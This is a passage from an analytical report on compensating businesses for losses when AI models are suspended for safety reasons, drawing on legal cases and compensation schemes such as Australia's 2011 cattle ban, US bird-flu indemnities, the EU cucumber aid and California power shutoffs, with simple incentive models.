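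Neither duty to pay would help much with an online AI model, which is not a food business and probably does not count as goods. Parliament could write a similar rule for AI but would have to decide whose losses to include. In the 19-day example, compensating only the model's owner would cost $38 million, and including deployers would add $190 million. A deployer's right to use a model is also not obviously an interest in the model itself.

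### Australia's cattle ban

On 30 May 2011, Australian television showed workers in Indonesian slaughterhouses treating Australian cattle with great cruelty. Three days later, the agriculture minister, Joe Ludwig, banned exports to 12 named facilities, but could exempt any that met international welfare standards. On 7 June, he stopped all livestock exports to Indonesia for up to six months, with no exceptions. The year before, Australia had sent Indonesia nearly 520,000 cattle, worth about A$400 million. Ludwig repealed the ban on 7 July, after setting up a new system to control how importers treated the animals.

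Brett Cattle Company, which ran a large station in the Northern Territory, sued on behalf of everyone in the trade. It relied on misfeasance in public office, a tort that covers deliberate or reckless abuse of official power but not carelessness. The company had to prove that the ban was invalid and that the minister knew this or did not care whether it was valid.

The claim succeeded in the Federal Court of Australia's *Brett Cattle Company Pty Ltd v Minister for Agriculture* (2020). Justice Rares held that a total ban was unreasonable because some exporters could already ensure that cattle were treated humanely up to slaughter, or could quickly arrange it. The minister knew about these exporters. His order five days earlier had included a power to make exceptions, and he had no legal advice that he could leave that power out.

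The judge accepted that the cruelty was real and that the minister could lawfully have restricted exports. The exporters could therefore recover only the extra losses caused by imposing a total ban instead of a lawful ban with exceptions. Both sides later agreed that this came to 88,000 cattle in 2011. The exporters also wanted damages for 2012 and 2013, arguing that the ban had offended Indonesia and led it to set lower import quotas. The trial judge attributed the low quotas to Indonesia's long-standing policy of producing its own beef. The exporters' appeal failed on 15 May 2026, according to Sprintlaw's *Brett Cattle Company Pty Ltd v Minister for Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry*. *Federal Court rejects live exporters' appeal* (Newton, 2026) reports that damages remain based on 88,000 cattle.

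Brett Cattle received A$3 million, but in December 2022 it was the only claimant to have been paid, according to The New Daily (2022). The government offered the others A$215 million. The Australian Department of Finance's *Comcover Matters* records that they were claiming for up to 800,000 lost exports, and Farming Ahead reports that they offered to settle for A$510 million. At the average export price in 2010, about A$770 a head, 88,000 cattle would have been worth A$68 million and 800,000 about A$615 million. The government's offer presumably also allows for other losses and more than a decade of interest.

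The live export ban lasted a month. *Cattle producers die waiting for live export justice* (Beef Central, 2026) gives an opposition senator's account of the wait for compensation. In early November 2026, officials told a Senate committee that the government had made no new offer since the appeal. The court had ordered that a referee work out how to divide the losses, but the role was still vacant. The senator said that some producers had died before the case was resolved.

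A developer could make the exporters' argument if a government stopped every use of a model because of one dangerous use. If the developer could reliably block hacking requests, for example, a total suspension would also stop translators and accountants from using the model for no good reason. But under the Australian rule, the developer would still have to prove that the official knew the order might be invalid and went ahead anyway.

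### When the developer is wrong

Developers can make the same mistakes as governments. For example, a safety team might see a model produce working malware, withdraw the model for 19 days, and then discover that the malware was already in the test files.

Some suspension clauses, including one of Anthropic's, let the developer suspend service based on a reasonable belief, even if that belief proves wrong. California law generally requires a company to use its discretion under a contract in good faith. A developer that cited safety when it wanted to save computing power would not be acting in good faith. A developer that honestly relied on a single unrepeated test would meet the good-faith requirement, but a customer could still argue that its belief was unreasonable.

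Most deployers would gain little from winning that argument, because standard terms exclude lost profits. The argument matters more to large customers that have negotiated their own contracts.

One such customer was Danone, the French food company. In August 2013, its supplier Fonterra, New Zealand's largest dairy company, warned that some of its whey protein might contain the bacterium that causes botulism. Danone recalled baby formula in several countries. Further tests found a related bacterium that does not cause botulism. In 2017, arbitrators ordered Fonterra to pay Danone €105 million. Fonterra complained that the arbitrators had not fully respected the limits on liability in its contract. Arbitration is private, so it is hard to know whether Fonterra lost because of the false alarm, because of the way it had made and tested the protein, or both. But the award suggests that a liability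 cap may not protect a developer whose own poor work caused the alarm.

### Suing whoever raised the alarm

A developer might want to sue an outsider whose warning led to the suspension. In the United States, it would generally have to prove that the warning was false and that the outsider knew this or did not care whether it was true. Apple growers in Washington state sued the broadcaster CBS over a 1989 report that a chemical sprayed on apples caused cancer. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1995 because they had not shown that the report was false.

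Such claims can still be expensive. Beef Products, a meat company, sued ABC over 2012 reports about a product that critics called "pink slime". The case settled during trial in 2017, and ABC's owner, Disney, disclosed a cost of $177 million.

Anthropic would have had little chance of winning such a claim against Amazon over the June 2026 suspension, because it accepted that the bypass was real and disputed only how much it mattered. US law also broadly protects people who ask the government to act, so a claim over a report to the White House would be even harder to win. A developer that paid an outside laboratory for a safety test could sue for breach of contract if the laboratory did the test badly, but the laboratory would probably have capped its liability too.

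### Would liability make officials timid?

The majority in the grape case thought that the threat of a claim would make officials delay. Officials never have complete information, and someone who might face a claim for $210 million has a strong reason to wait for one more test. Waiting would have been safer for the head of the FDA, but people might have eaten poisoned fruit in the meantime. Officials may be inclined to wait even without this threat, because businesses that lose money know whom to blame, while people saved by a suspension seldom find out.

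The dissenting judges replied that liability for careless testing would rightly put pressure on the people doing the tests. They compared the FDA to the Coast Guard, which can choose whether to run a lighthouse but must pay if it runs one carelessly and a ship is damaged. Judging whether technicians followed a laboratory manual is also ordinary work for a court.

The dissent came close to conceding a problem with this reply when it said that, if tests for cyanide were unreliable, the head of the FDA might do better to withdraw the grapes without testing them. A government that had to pay for careless tests, but never for decisions made without tests, could save money by testing less. That would be a bad result for AI, where safety tests are new and officials need more of them.

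The Australian case gives little support to the fear that liability makes officials timid. Two days before the ban, the minister asked what compensation claims might cost. He still chose a total ban, perhaps because the government would pay rather than him. The threat of liability did not make him careful either. Justice Rares treated the minister's question about compensation as evidence that he knew the ban might be invalid, so other officials might avoid asking.

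The British notices avoid part of this problem. An arbitrator under section 14 asks whether the product broke a safety rule and does not need to examine what the official was thinking or how well the council ran its tests. A small council might still hesitate to act against a large company. If the national treasury paid the compensation instead, the council would have less reason to hesitate but also less reason to check its evidence.

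This approach would be harder to apply to AI. An arbitrator can look up the safety rule for a toy or an electric heater, but there is no agreed rule for how easy a model's safeguards must be to bypass before the model counts as dangerous. An arbitrator reviewing the June suspension would have had to decide without one whether the bypass was serious enough to justify the order.

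## Can public compensation funds cover the losses?

A compensation fund is money that a government or industry sets aside to pay a defined class of losses without a lawsuit. A fund could pay deployers part of their losses from an AI suspension, probably faster than a court would. But existing funds seldom replace the income a business loses while it waits to resume work, and that income is most of what deployers lose. In the 19-day example, paying half of the deployers' losses would cost $95 million. If such a suspension happened once in ten years, a levy of about 1.3% on the developer's revenue would raise that amount.

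### Five choices

A fund's designers must decide who pays in, what triggers payment, which losses the fund covers, what share of them it pays, and what conduct disqualifies a claimant. The table compares three existing or past schemes.

| Choice | US bird flu culls | EU vegetable support, 2011 | US nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Taxpayers | The EU's farm budget | Reactor operators |
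| Trigger | Officials order the killing of a flock | A grower withdraws vegetables from sale or leaves them unharvested | An accident or a precautionary evacuation |
| Losses covered | Birds, eggs and clean-up | Five kinds of vegetable | Harm to the public and evacuation costs |
| Share paid | Market value of birds still alive | At most about half the usual price | All of it, up to roughly $16 billion in total |
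| What disqualifies a claimant | On some farms, failing an inspection | Payment from another source for the same vegetables | Failing to limit one's own loss |

It would be hard to define which events should trigger payments from an AI compensation fund. A fund that covered only losses from government orders would pay nothing when a developer withdrew a model voluntarily. After the June 2026 order, administrators would also have had to decide whether American customers qualified, since the order applied only to foreign nationals. Defining eligibility narrowly may leave money unspent, as happened in the first months of BP's fund for rig workers.

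### Payments for slaughtered poultry

When bird flu reaches an American poultry farm, officials have the whole flock killed, including birds that seem healthy. The US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service then pays the owner what the birds would have been worth without the disease. The payment is generous in one way, because the virus kills nearly every bird it infects and a sick flock is worth almost nothing.

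The payment does not cover the income the farm loses while its barns are empty. According to APHIS's *HPAI Response Poultry Indemnity Valuation* (2023), the payment is meant to encourage prompt reporting and good precautions, "not to secure or protect producers from all consequences of disease". APHIS also pays nothing for birds that have already died of the virus, so a farmer who delays reporting loses money. APHIS pays separately for disposing of the birds and disinfecting the barns.

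Suppose a farm has 100,000 hens worth $8 each, and 20,000 die before officials count the flock. The farm receives $640,000 for the other 80,000, but nothing for the eggs it can't sell while it waits for new hens to start laying, which may take up to 20 weeks.

A deployer would get little from a fund with these rules, because a suspension destroys nothing it owns. The fund might pay for testing a substitute model, which is a little like disinfecting a barn. But the deployer is more like a healthy farm that may face restrictions on moving its birds because it is near an infected one. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would extend payments to all poultry producers in the zones around infected farms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present* (2025).

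Even without such payments, the scheme is expensive. The Congressional Research Service reports that APHIS committed $1.811 billion to the outbreak between February 2022 and February 2025, including $1.195 billion for birds and eggs. WOAH's *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (2026) reports that the outbreak had affected 212 million birds by April 2026. Shoppers, who are in a position much like that of an AI system's users, got no compensation when eggs reached a record $6.23 a dozen in March 2025.

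APHIS has gradually attached conditions to its compensation. In the 2014–2015 outbreak, it at first paid farms in full whether or not they had a plan for keeping disease out. From 2016, larger farms had to declare that they had a plan and were following it. A 2018 rule added a paperwork check every two years.

These checks did not work well enough. By November 2024, 67 commercial farms had been infected at least twice in the current outbreak, and 19 of them three or more times. APHIS had paid these farms about $227 million for their birds, according to the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), which contains the stricter rule that took effect that December.

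To stay eligible for compensation under the new rule, a farm that has had the virus must normally pass an in-person inspection before it restocks and a remote one every six months after that. A farm in the buffer zone, usually three to ten kilometres from an infected farm, must pass an inspection before it brings in birds it wants APHIS to cover. If a farmer moves birds into the zone immediately around an infected farm and they catch the virus within 14 days after the restrictions end, APHIS pays nothing for them. Smaller farms, such as those with fewer than 75,000 laying hens, do not need inspections.

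APHIS chose six months because none of the previously infected farms that volunteered for an inspection were reinfected in the 180 days after it. This is weak evidence that inspections work, since careful farmers were probably more likely to volunteer.

### How payments affect reporting and care

A generous payment encourages farmers to report disease but gives them less reason to prevent it. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, used a mathematical model to ask how a government could encourage both reporting and prevention.

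In the model, a farmer who dislikes risk decides how much to spend on precautions while the herd is healthy. Spending more makes infection less likely and reduces the share of animals that fall ill. The government cannot see what the farmer spends. If the herd becomes infected, the farmer either reports the infection or hides it and tries to sell the animals. The government has a fixed chance of discovering a hidden infection.

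Paying for every loss would remove the reason to take precautions. For example, a farm that earns $100,000 a year before spending $5,000 on precautions keeps $95,000 if its herd stays healthy. If the herd becomes infected, the farm stops spending on precautions and full compensation brings its income back to $100,000, so the farmer is $5,000 better off than with a healthy herd.

A smaller payment restores the reason for care but makes hiding the disease more attractive, so the model adds a fine for farmers caught hiding it. In a simplified version that ignores later years and the farmer's dislike of risk, let *T* be the payment for reporting, *S* the sale price of the animals if the farmer gets away with hiding the disease, *q* the chance of discovery and *F* the fine. A farmer who is caught receives *T* − *F*. Reporting is at least as profitable as hiding if:

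*T* ≥ *q*(*T* − *F*) + (1 − *q*)*S*

The fine must therefore be at least (1 − *q*)(*S* − *T*)/*q*. If the payment *T* is $300,000, the animals would sell for *S* = $400,000 and the chance of discovery *q* is 25%, the fine must be at least $300,000. The government could impose a fine of that size by paying nothing to a farmer who hid the disease.

Because the fine gives farmers a reason to report, the government can design the payment to encourage care. In the model, the best payment is relatively high when few animals are ill and relatively low when many are, because a widespread infection suggests that the farmer was careless. Gramig and colleagues criticised the US system for paying more as more animals became infected, without penalising farmers who failed to report. They preferred the approach in Belgium and the Netherlands, which paid nothing for dead animals and only part of the value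 of sick ones.

The result comes from theory, not from data on how farmers behave. It also holds only if the number of sick animals is a good sign of how careful the farmer was. The paper accepts that this may not be so for very contagious diseases such as bird flu, which can infect careful farms too.

A fund for deployers would have a similar problem. A deployer with large losses might have neglected to arrange a fallback model, or its product might work on only one model. The fund would need to check how each deployer had prepared, as APHIS now does with farms.

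### The wrong cucumbers

In May 2011, a rare strain of *E. coli* began making people ill in northern Germany. Hamburg's health senator announced that tests had found the bacterium on Spanish cucumbers. Further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain, and investigators eventually traced the outbreak to fenugreek sprouts. The outbreak made 4,075 people ill and killed 50, and Spanish cucumber growers lost perhaps as much as $200 million a week, according to Food Safety News' *German Court Spanish Cucumber Grower Should Be Compensated for Being Wrongly Accused* (2015).

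German authorities had also advised people not to eat raw tomatoes and lettuce, and sales fell across the EU. EU farm ministers rejected a €150 million support package as too small, then approved €210 million in June. Spain, France, Poland and Slovakia voted against the larger package because they wanted more help for more farmers, according to Just Food's *EU member states approve EUR210m E. coli aid package*.

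*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 585/2011* (2011) allowed growers to claim compensation for cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuce (including endives), courgettes and sweet peppers that they withdrew from sale or left unharvested between 26 May and 30 June. The basic rate was €24 per 100 kg for cucumbers and €33.20 for tomatoes, so a grower who withdrew 50 tonnes of cucumbers would have received €12,000. Members of growers' organisations could get somewhat more through them.

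The scheme aimed to pay no more than half the usual June price, according to FDBusiness' *€210 Million EU Emergency Aid Package for Fresh Vegetables Producers*. Growers who sold their cucumbers at a very low price, instead of withdrawing them, got no compensation for the gap between that price and the usual one. The Commission could have reduced every payment by the same percentage if claims exceeded the budget, but it instead raised the budget to €227 million and paid all claims at the set rates.

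By a rough estimate, Spanish growers were losing $200 million a week. The whole compensation budget would have covered less than two weeks of those losses, and growers in other countries shared the money. But the scheme was quick, and growers did not have to prove that Hamburg had been careless. They had to apply by 11 July, and governments had to pay them by 15 October, less than five months after the false alarm.

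Growers who went to court waited much longer. Frunet, a Spanish cooperative, sued Hamburg in late November 2011, according to The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011). A court ruled in 2015 that the city owed it compensation, and Hamburg immediately said it would appeal, according to FreshPlaza's *City of Hamburg sentenced to pay damages*. The city settled more than six years after the outbreak and paid Frunet and another Spanish company each a mid-six-figure sum in euros. The claim had reportedly been for almost €2.3 million.

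Two German growers of rocket, a salad leaf, sued the federal government over its warnings and recovered nothing. The appeal court indicated that the warnings had been lawful and accurate enough given the uncertain information at the time, according to *2011 EHEC crisis*, an account by Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that defended the government. The growers then withdrew their appeals. Hamburg had a weaker position because it had blamed a particular product from a particular country.

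### Nuclear accidents and proposals for AI

Proposals for compensating AI losses often use the US nuclear industry's scheme as a model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion.

This money can pay for one kind of precaution. If officials evacuate an area because a reactor poses an imminent danger, the scheme covers the resulting liability even if no radiation escapes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 people for lost wages.

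However, the Act excludes the loss of use of an operator's own property at the site. If a regulator closes an undamaged reactor as a precaution, neither its owner nor a factory that buys its electricity can claim for lost income under it. Congress wanted to ensure that accident victims were paid and to encourage companies to build reactors by limiting their liability. A shutdown does not injure large numbers of people, and customers can usually get electricity from other power stations.

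Trout would apply the nuclear model to accidents that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer alone would be liable, even if it had taken care, and would have to carry insurance. Its liability would be capped, because he thinks raising the cap far above about $200 billion would reduce AI companies' activity without making them more careful.

Trout's definition includes near misses, which might well lead to a suspension, but the scheme would not cover deployers' lost income. The government support that Trout suggests for the largest risks would resemble existing programmes for terrorism and nuclear accidents. The US terrorism programme shares the cost of claims on private insurers' policies. A similar programme for AI would do little for deployers unless insurers first began to cover deliberate suspensions.

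*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes guarantee schemes modelled on those in finance and funded at least partly by the AI industry. These would compensate people whose lawsuits had little chance because the harm was unforeseeable or because suing was too expensive or complex. A small deployer with a good claim might qualify if arbitration would cost more than the deployer could win. But most deployers' claims fail because their contracts exclude lost profits, even though the losses are easy to foresee. Like Trout's proposal, this one is not designed to cover income lost in a suspension.

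### Would a fund encourage risky reliance?

One objection to a fund is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Suppose a deployer expects one 19-day suspension every ten years and would lose $380,000 without a fallback model or $114,000 with one. The fallback saves it an average of $26,600 a year, so it is worth having if keeping it ready costs $20,000 a year.

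| What the fund pays after a suspension | Deployer's average yearly saving from a fallback | Worth $20,000 a year? |
|---|---:|---|
| Nothing | $26,600 | Yes |
| Half the deployer's actual loss | $13,300 | No |
| A fixed $190,000 | $26,600 | Yes |
| A fixed $57,000, half the loss with a fallback | $26,600 | Yes |

The objection therefore applies to a fund that pays a share of each deployer's actual loss, but not to one that pays the same amount whether or not the deployer has prepared. A fixed payment of $190,000 would overcompensate deployers with a good fallback, but $57,000 would not. A fund could also refuse to pay deployers that had never tested a fallback, though it would need an exception for products that can run on only one model.

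A fund might also make deployers less careful about which developer they choose. Suppose one developer's model has a 20% chance of a 19-day suspension each year and another's has a 5% chance. A deployer with no fallback would lose an average of $76,000 a year with the first model and $19,000 with the second, a difference of $57,000. If the fund pays half of the losses, the difference to the deployer falls to $28,500, and it might choose the riskier model to save $30,000 in fees.

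Charging the riskier developer a higher levy could correct this. If each developer paid the average cost of its own suspensions and passed it on in its prices, the riskier model would cost the deployer $28,500 a year more, restoring the full difference of $57,000. But nobody knows how likely each model is to be suspended. A flat levy would be simpler, though careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

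Evidence from poultry farms partly supports the objection. APHIS worried that farmers might neglect precautions because they expected the agency to pay. But it also found that wild birds were the main way the virus reached farms, and some farms near wetlands may simply have been unlucky. Farmers who lost their flocks also bore months of lost income, which gave them a strong reason to avoid infection.

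### What levy would raise $95 million?

A $95 million payment is 13% of the example developer's annual revenue of $730 million. If the developer has a one-in-ten chance of such a suspension each year, the fund needs an average of $9.5 million a year, or 1.3% of that revenue.

| Share of revenue needed, by frequency of suspension | Once in 50 years | Once in 10 years | Once in 4 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
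| Deployers have no fallback (fund pays $95 million) | 0.26% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Deployers can use a fallback (fund pays $28.5 million) | 0.08% | 0.39% | 0.98% |

These rates leave out the fund's running costs. They also depend on the assumption that deployers lose $5 for every $1 of revenue the developer loses. No reliable estimate of that ratio exists for a real AI suspension, and the ratio could be much lower where deployers can switch models easily.

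Like an insurer whose customers all use one model, the fund might face a suspension in its first year. It would then have collected only $9.5 million and would need to borrow $85.5 million. For animal disease emergencies, the Department of Agriculture has drawn on a government corporation that can borrow up to $30 billion from the US Treasury. An AI fund might need to borrow on a similar scale. If a government suspended all the models of a developer with annual sales of $93 billion, the figure FutureSearch forecast for Anthropic, half of the deployers' losses over 19 days would be about $12 billion at the same ratio.

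A fund that cannot borrow could cut every payment by the same percentage, as the EU's rules allowed in 2011. With $50 million available for $95 million of claims, each deployer would receive about 53% of what the fund had promised, or 26% of its loss.

Developers would probably pass at least part of the levy on to their customers. If the developer in the example passed on all of it, the average deployer would pay about $19,000 more a year for the model and receive $190,000 once every ten years. Deployers as a group would then pay for their own compensation. They would still benefit, because a small company can survive paying $19,000 a year more easily than a sudden loss of $380,000.

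## Does the allocation of losses speed up or delay suspension?

The allocation of losses can speed up or delay suspension, depending on who decides. A developer has a reason to wait if it must compensate its customers for a suspension, and a reason to suspend too readily if it pays only for the harm its model causes. Compensation may make deployers quicker to stop using a dangerous model, but also more willing to depend on one. The most useful evidence comes from California, where electricity companies are liable for the fires their power lines start but not for what customers lose when the power is cut to prevent a fire. In 2019 the companies cut off millions of people, perhaps more than the danger justified.

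### When a suspension is worth its cost

Suspending a model benefits society if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the suspension prevents a harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *C* is everyone's losses from the suspension. In the 19-day example, *C* is $285 million. If the suspension has a 5% chance of preventing a $10 billion harm, its expected benefit is $500 million, which is $215 million more than it costs. It would be worthwhile at any probability above 2.85%, which is $285 million divided by $10 billion.

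If each such suspension has a 5% chance of preventing harm, about 19 out of 20 will prevent nothing. A developer that avoided all 19, which many people would call mistakes, would also have to accept the harm in the twentieth case.

Here *p* is the chance that suspension prevents the harm, which can be lower than the chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of causing the harm with this model, but in half of those cases they could cause it with a rival's model instead. Then *p* is 2.5%, the expected benefit of suspension is $250 million, and suspension is not worth its cost. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June.

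A good fallback makes suspension worthwhile at a lower probability. With the 70% fallback from the earlier example, the total loss is $152 million and the threshold falls to 1.52%.

### The developer's decision

A developer has a financial reason to count only the costs it would pay. Suppose it would pay at most $1 billion for the $10 billion harm, because a larger bill would bankrupt it. If the harm has a 5% probability, suspending saves the developer an expected $50 million. It suspends if it bears only its own $38 million loss, but not if it must compensate everyone, which raises its cost of suspending to $285 million. If it is also liable for the full $10 billion, its expected saving rises to $500 million and it suspends.

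The table shows how high the probability must be before the developer suspends.

| What the developer pays for the suspension | It pays at most $1 billion for the harm | It pays the full $10 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only its own loss ($38 million) | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| Everyone's losses ($285 million) | 28.5% | 2.85% |

The developer uses the right threshold, 2.85%, when it pays for everything. It would also do so if it paid equal shares of both bills. If it pays a share *c* of the suspension's cost and a share *h* of the harm, it suspends when

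*p* > (*c* / *h*) × (*C* / *H*)

In the top left of the table, the developer pays 13.3% of the cost of suspension and 10% of the harm, so its threshold for suspending is a third too high. In the top right, it pays for all the harm but only 13.3% of the cost, so it suspends far too readily. If the probability of harm is 1%, for example, the developer would spend $38 million to avoid an expected bill of $100 million, but the suspension would cost society $285 million in total.

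Fairly small payments can change the decision. A full service credit for every deployer, worth $22 million, would raise the developer's cost of suspending from $38 million to $60 million. That is more than the $50 million suspending would save, so the developer would no longer do it. Competition can have the same effect even if the developer pays no compensation. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model for safety may fall behind competitors that do not. If a tenth of the example developer's customers left for a year, it would lose another $73 million of revenue. Much of that money would go to rivals and so would not be a loss to society, but the prospect of losing it would still discourage the developer from suspending.

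These calculations assume that the developer cares only about money and knows the probability. Directors may also care about the people a model could hurt, and nobody can reliably tell a 3% risk from a 5% one in a new AI system. The figures are better evidence of whether a rule speeds up or delays suspension than of when a real company would suspend.

### Deployers and regulators

A deployer can make the same comparison when it decides whether to stop using a model. Suppose the 500 deployers contribute equally to the danger, so that each one's use carries a 5% chance of causing $20 million in harm. If one deployer stops for 19 days, it loses $380,000, its users lose $114,000 and the developer loses $76,000 in fees. These losses total $570,000, less than the expected harm of $1 million, so stopping is worthwhile.

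But if the deployer could pay at most $5 million for the harm, stopping would save it an expected $250,000 and cost it $380,000, so it would carry on. If a compensation fund paid half its loss, stopping would cost it $190,000, and the deployer would stop. If it instead had to compensate its users and received nothing itself, stopping would cost it $494,000.

Compensation speeds up a suspension if the decision-maker receives it and delays one if the decision-maker has to pay it. Governments compensate farmers who report sick animals because the payments encourage prompt reporting. A fund would encourage deployers to suspend a system sooner only if it covered suspensions they chose themselves, and it would then need to check that they had stopped because of a real danger.

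A regulator usually pays nothing when it orders a suspension. If it considered only the harm, it would order one at any probability of harm above zero. At a probability of 1%, it would impose $285 million of losses on others to prevent an expected $100 million of harm. If it had to pay the $285 million from its own budget and gave full weight to the harm, it would use the correct threshold of 2.85%.

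But a regulator may get little credit for disasters that never happen. If it gave the harm half its true weight, full compensation would raise its threshold to 5.7%, and it would not act at 5%. A regulator with an annual budget of $100 million could not pay, however great the danger. Officials' personal caution could add to the delay, as the judges in the Chilean grape case feared.

### How compensation affects reliance

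Compensation also changes what businesses do before a suspension. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) concludes that if a government's decision to take land for a public project does not depend on how owners use it, paying them nothing is efficient and paying them in full is not. An owner who expects full payment has no financial reason to avoid building a house where the government may soon build a road.

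Suppose a deployer can spend $100,000 fitting its product more closely to one model. The work will bring in $110,000 if the model stays available, but there is a 20% chance that the government will permanently withdraw the model and the work will bring in nothing. The average return is $88,000, so the work is not worth doing. If the government promises to make up the lost $110,000, the deployer receives $110,000 either way and goes ahead. It gains $10,000, but taxpayers lose an average of $22,000, so society is $12,000 worse off on average.

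Partial compensation can cause the same problem, as Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, showed with a mathematical model. Let *a* be the chance that the government acts, *B*₀ the investor's profit if it does not, and *B*₁ the profit if it does. An investment is worthwhile for society if

(1 − *a*)*B*₀ + *aB*₁ > 0

If the government covers a share *g* of the difference between the two profits, the investor adds *ag*(*B*₀ − *B*₁) to the left-hand side. The investor ignores the cost to taxpayers because its decision barely changes its own tax bill. In the example, *B*₀ is $10,000 and *B*₁ is a loss of $100,000, so the deployer goes ahead if *g* is above about 55%.

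Kaplow's alternative is private insurance. Kaplow (1986) argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that the risk of a change in government policy is in many ways like any other business risk, which governments normally leave to the market. An insurer that can see how heavily a deployer relies on one model can charge it a higher premium. If the insurer can't see this, it can still charge more for fuller cover, which gives a firm a reason to leave part of its loss uninsured. In the 1989 model, government relief does harm even then, because firms buy private cover on top of it and end up too well protected.

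This argument is harder to apply to AI as long as most insurers do not cover deliberate suspensions. Kaplow accepted that insurance markets sometimes fail, for example when a firm has discovered a danger through its own research and so knows better than its insurer how likely the government is to ban its product. An AI developer is in that position. Shareholders can protect themselves without insurance by owning shares in many companies, but the owner of a small deployer usually cannot.

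Another difficulty is that firms may wrongly assume that a suspension will never happen. Relief does not encourage such firms to take more risk, because they were already ignoring the possibility. Kaplow still preferred compulsory insurance to relief, because firms would learn from the premium how large the risk was before they invested.

Governments can also reduce the losses from a suspension by exempting existing customers. Kaplow classed such exemptions as a form of compensation and found them usually less efficient than cash. This makes sense for AI because an exempted customer can still cause harm with a dangerous model, while a customer who receives cash instead no longer has access to it.

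Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes that compensation leads to overinvestment. Miceli included the taxes that landowners pay and concluded that they would invest the right amount under any compensation rule. To get a similar result, an AI fund would probably need a levy that rose with each deployer's reliance on a model. A flat levy would leave the deployer in the example with the same reason to go ahead.

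Paying no compensation can also distort decisions if the government is reluctant to suspend a model that many businesses need. Blume and colleagues found that neither rule is generally efficient when owners' investments can influence the government's decision. A deployer that builds a hospital's records system around one model makes suspending that model more disruptive and so perhaps less likely, which means the deployer gains some protection by becoming more dependent on it.

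### Do governments act too freely when they do not pay?

Blume and colleagues argued against compensation, with one exception. If officials count only the costs that appear in their budget, a mistake economists call fiscal illusion, making the government pay may improve its decisions. Kaplow replied that officials may also undervalue a policy's benefits. A duty to pay would then correct only one of the two errors, and governments would do too little.

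An unusual Israeli law allowed a test of fiscal illusion. A local government could take up to 40% of a plot for uses such as roads and parks without paying. If it took more, it normally paid only for the part above 40%. In June 2001, the Israeli Supreme Court unexpectedly ruled that a government taking a whole plot had to pay for all of it. Taking 99% of a plot therefore cost 59% of its value, and taking all of it cost 100%.

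Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky (2015), in *Is the Government Fiscally Blind?*, examined 3,140 cases in which Tel Aviv took land between 1990 and 2014. Only 3% of cases involved between 35% and 45% of the plot, and most of those below 40% involved a quarter or less, whereas officials who cared mainly about their budget should often have taken just under 40%. Such officials should also have taken fewer whole plots after the 2001 ruling, but whole plots made up a larger share of cases after it than before.

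This is evidence against a strong version of fiscal illusion, but it does not show that payment has no effect. The ruling applied throughout Israel, so the study had no comparison group. The share of whole plots did drop in the first years after the ruling, although the city took little land then and a recession had reduced building. Officials had other reasons for restraint, including lawsuits, lost property tax and the cost of looking after land they did not need. A planner who needs a whole plot for a park may have no cheaper option.

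Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, argued more broadly that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. An official deciding whether to suspend an AI model might worry less about a $285 million bill than about angry businesses or news coverage of a disaster. Compensation could then make suspensions more frequent by reducing opposition from businesses, as Shavell feared it would for oil drilling.

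### California's power shutoffs

California's utilities cut the power in dry, windy weather because their lines can start fires. Power lines cause only about 10% of the state's wildfires but nearly half of the most damaging ones (Horing, Sue Wing and Lisk, 2023, *Economic Consequences of Wildfire Adaptation*). One of these, the Camp Fire of 2018, killed 85 people. A utility whose equipment starts a fire must pay for the damage even if it was not careless (Nong, 2020, *Addressing the Social Costs of De-Energizing Power Lines to Reduce Wildfire Risk*). The largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 after incurring about $30 billion in fire liabilities.

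The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the utilities, had been wary of shutoffs. In 2009 it rejected a shutoff programme proposed by San Diego Gas & Electric. It gave that company guidelines in 2012 and extended them to the other large private utilities in 2018, after what was then the state's most destructive fire season. A utility may cut the power only as a last resort and must first weigh the danger of fire against the danger of leaving people without electricity.

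PG&E's shutoffs grew quickly in autumn 2019, from 1,400 homes and businesses in the first, in September, to almost a million in those of October and November, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Playing with Fire*. Each home may house several people, and one October shutoff was due to reach 2.7 million people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The economics of California power blackouts* (2019).

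Anthony Gantner, a PG&E customer, sued on behalf of everyone affected by the shutoffs and claimed $2.5 billion for losses such as spoiled food, lack of running water and lost business. He accepted that the shutoffs were necessary but argued that PG&E had made them so by neglecting its lines for decades, much as a deployer might complain that a developer had skipped basic safety tests.

Anthony Gantner sought compensation for PG&E's power shutoffs but lost in the California Supreme Court's *Gantner v. PG&E Corp* (2023), because state law bars lawsuits that would interfere with the California Public Utilities Commission's supervision of utilities. The court reasoned that if utilities had to pay for shutoffs, they might let that cost influence a decision that should depend on public safety. It accepted that liability might encourage PG&E to maintain its lines better, as Gantner argued, but said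 that customers left without compensation would have to turn to the legislature. The Ninth Circuit then ended his claim in *Anthony Gantner v. PG&E Corporation*.

The court did not decide whether customers could sue over a shutoff that broke the CPUC's rules, or whether PG&E's own terms protected the company. Those terms, like an AI provider's, let PG&E cut off service when it alone judged this necessary for safety, and PG&E argued that it owed nothing for doing so.

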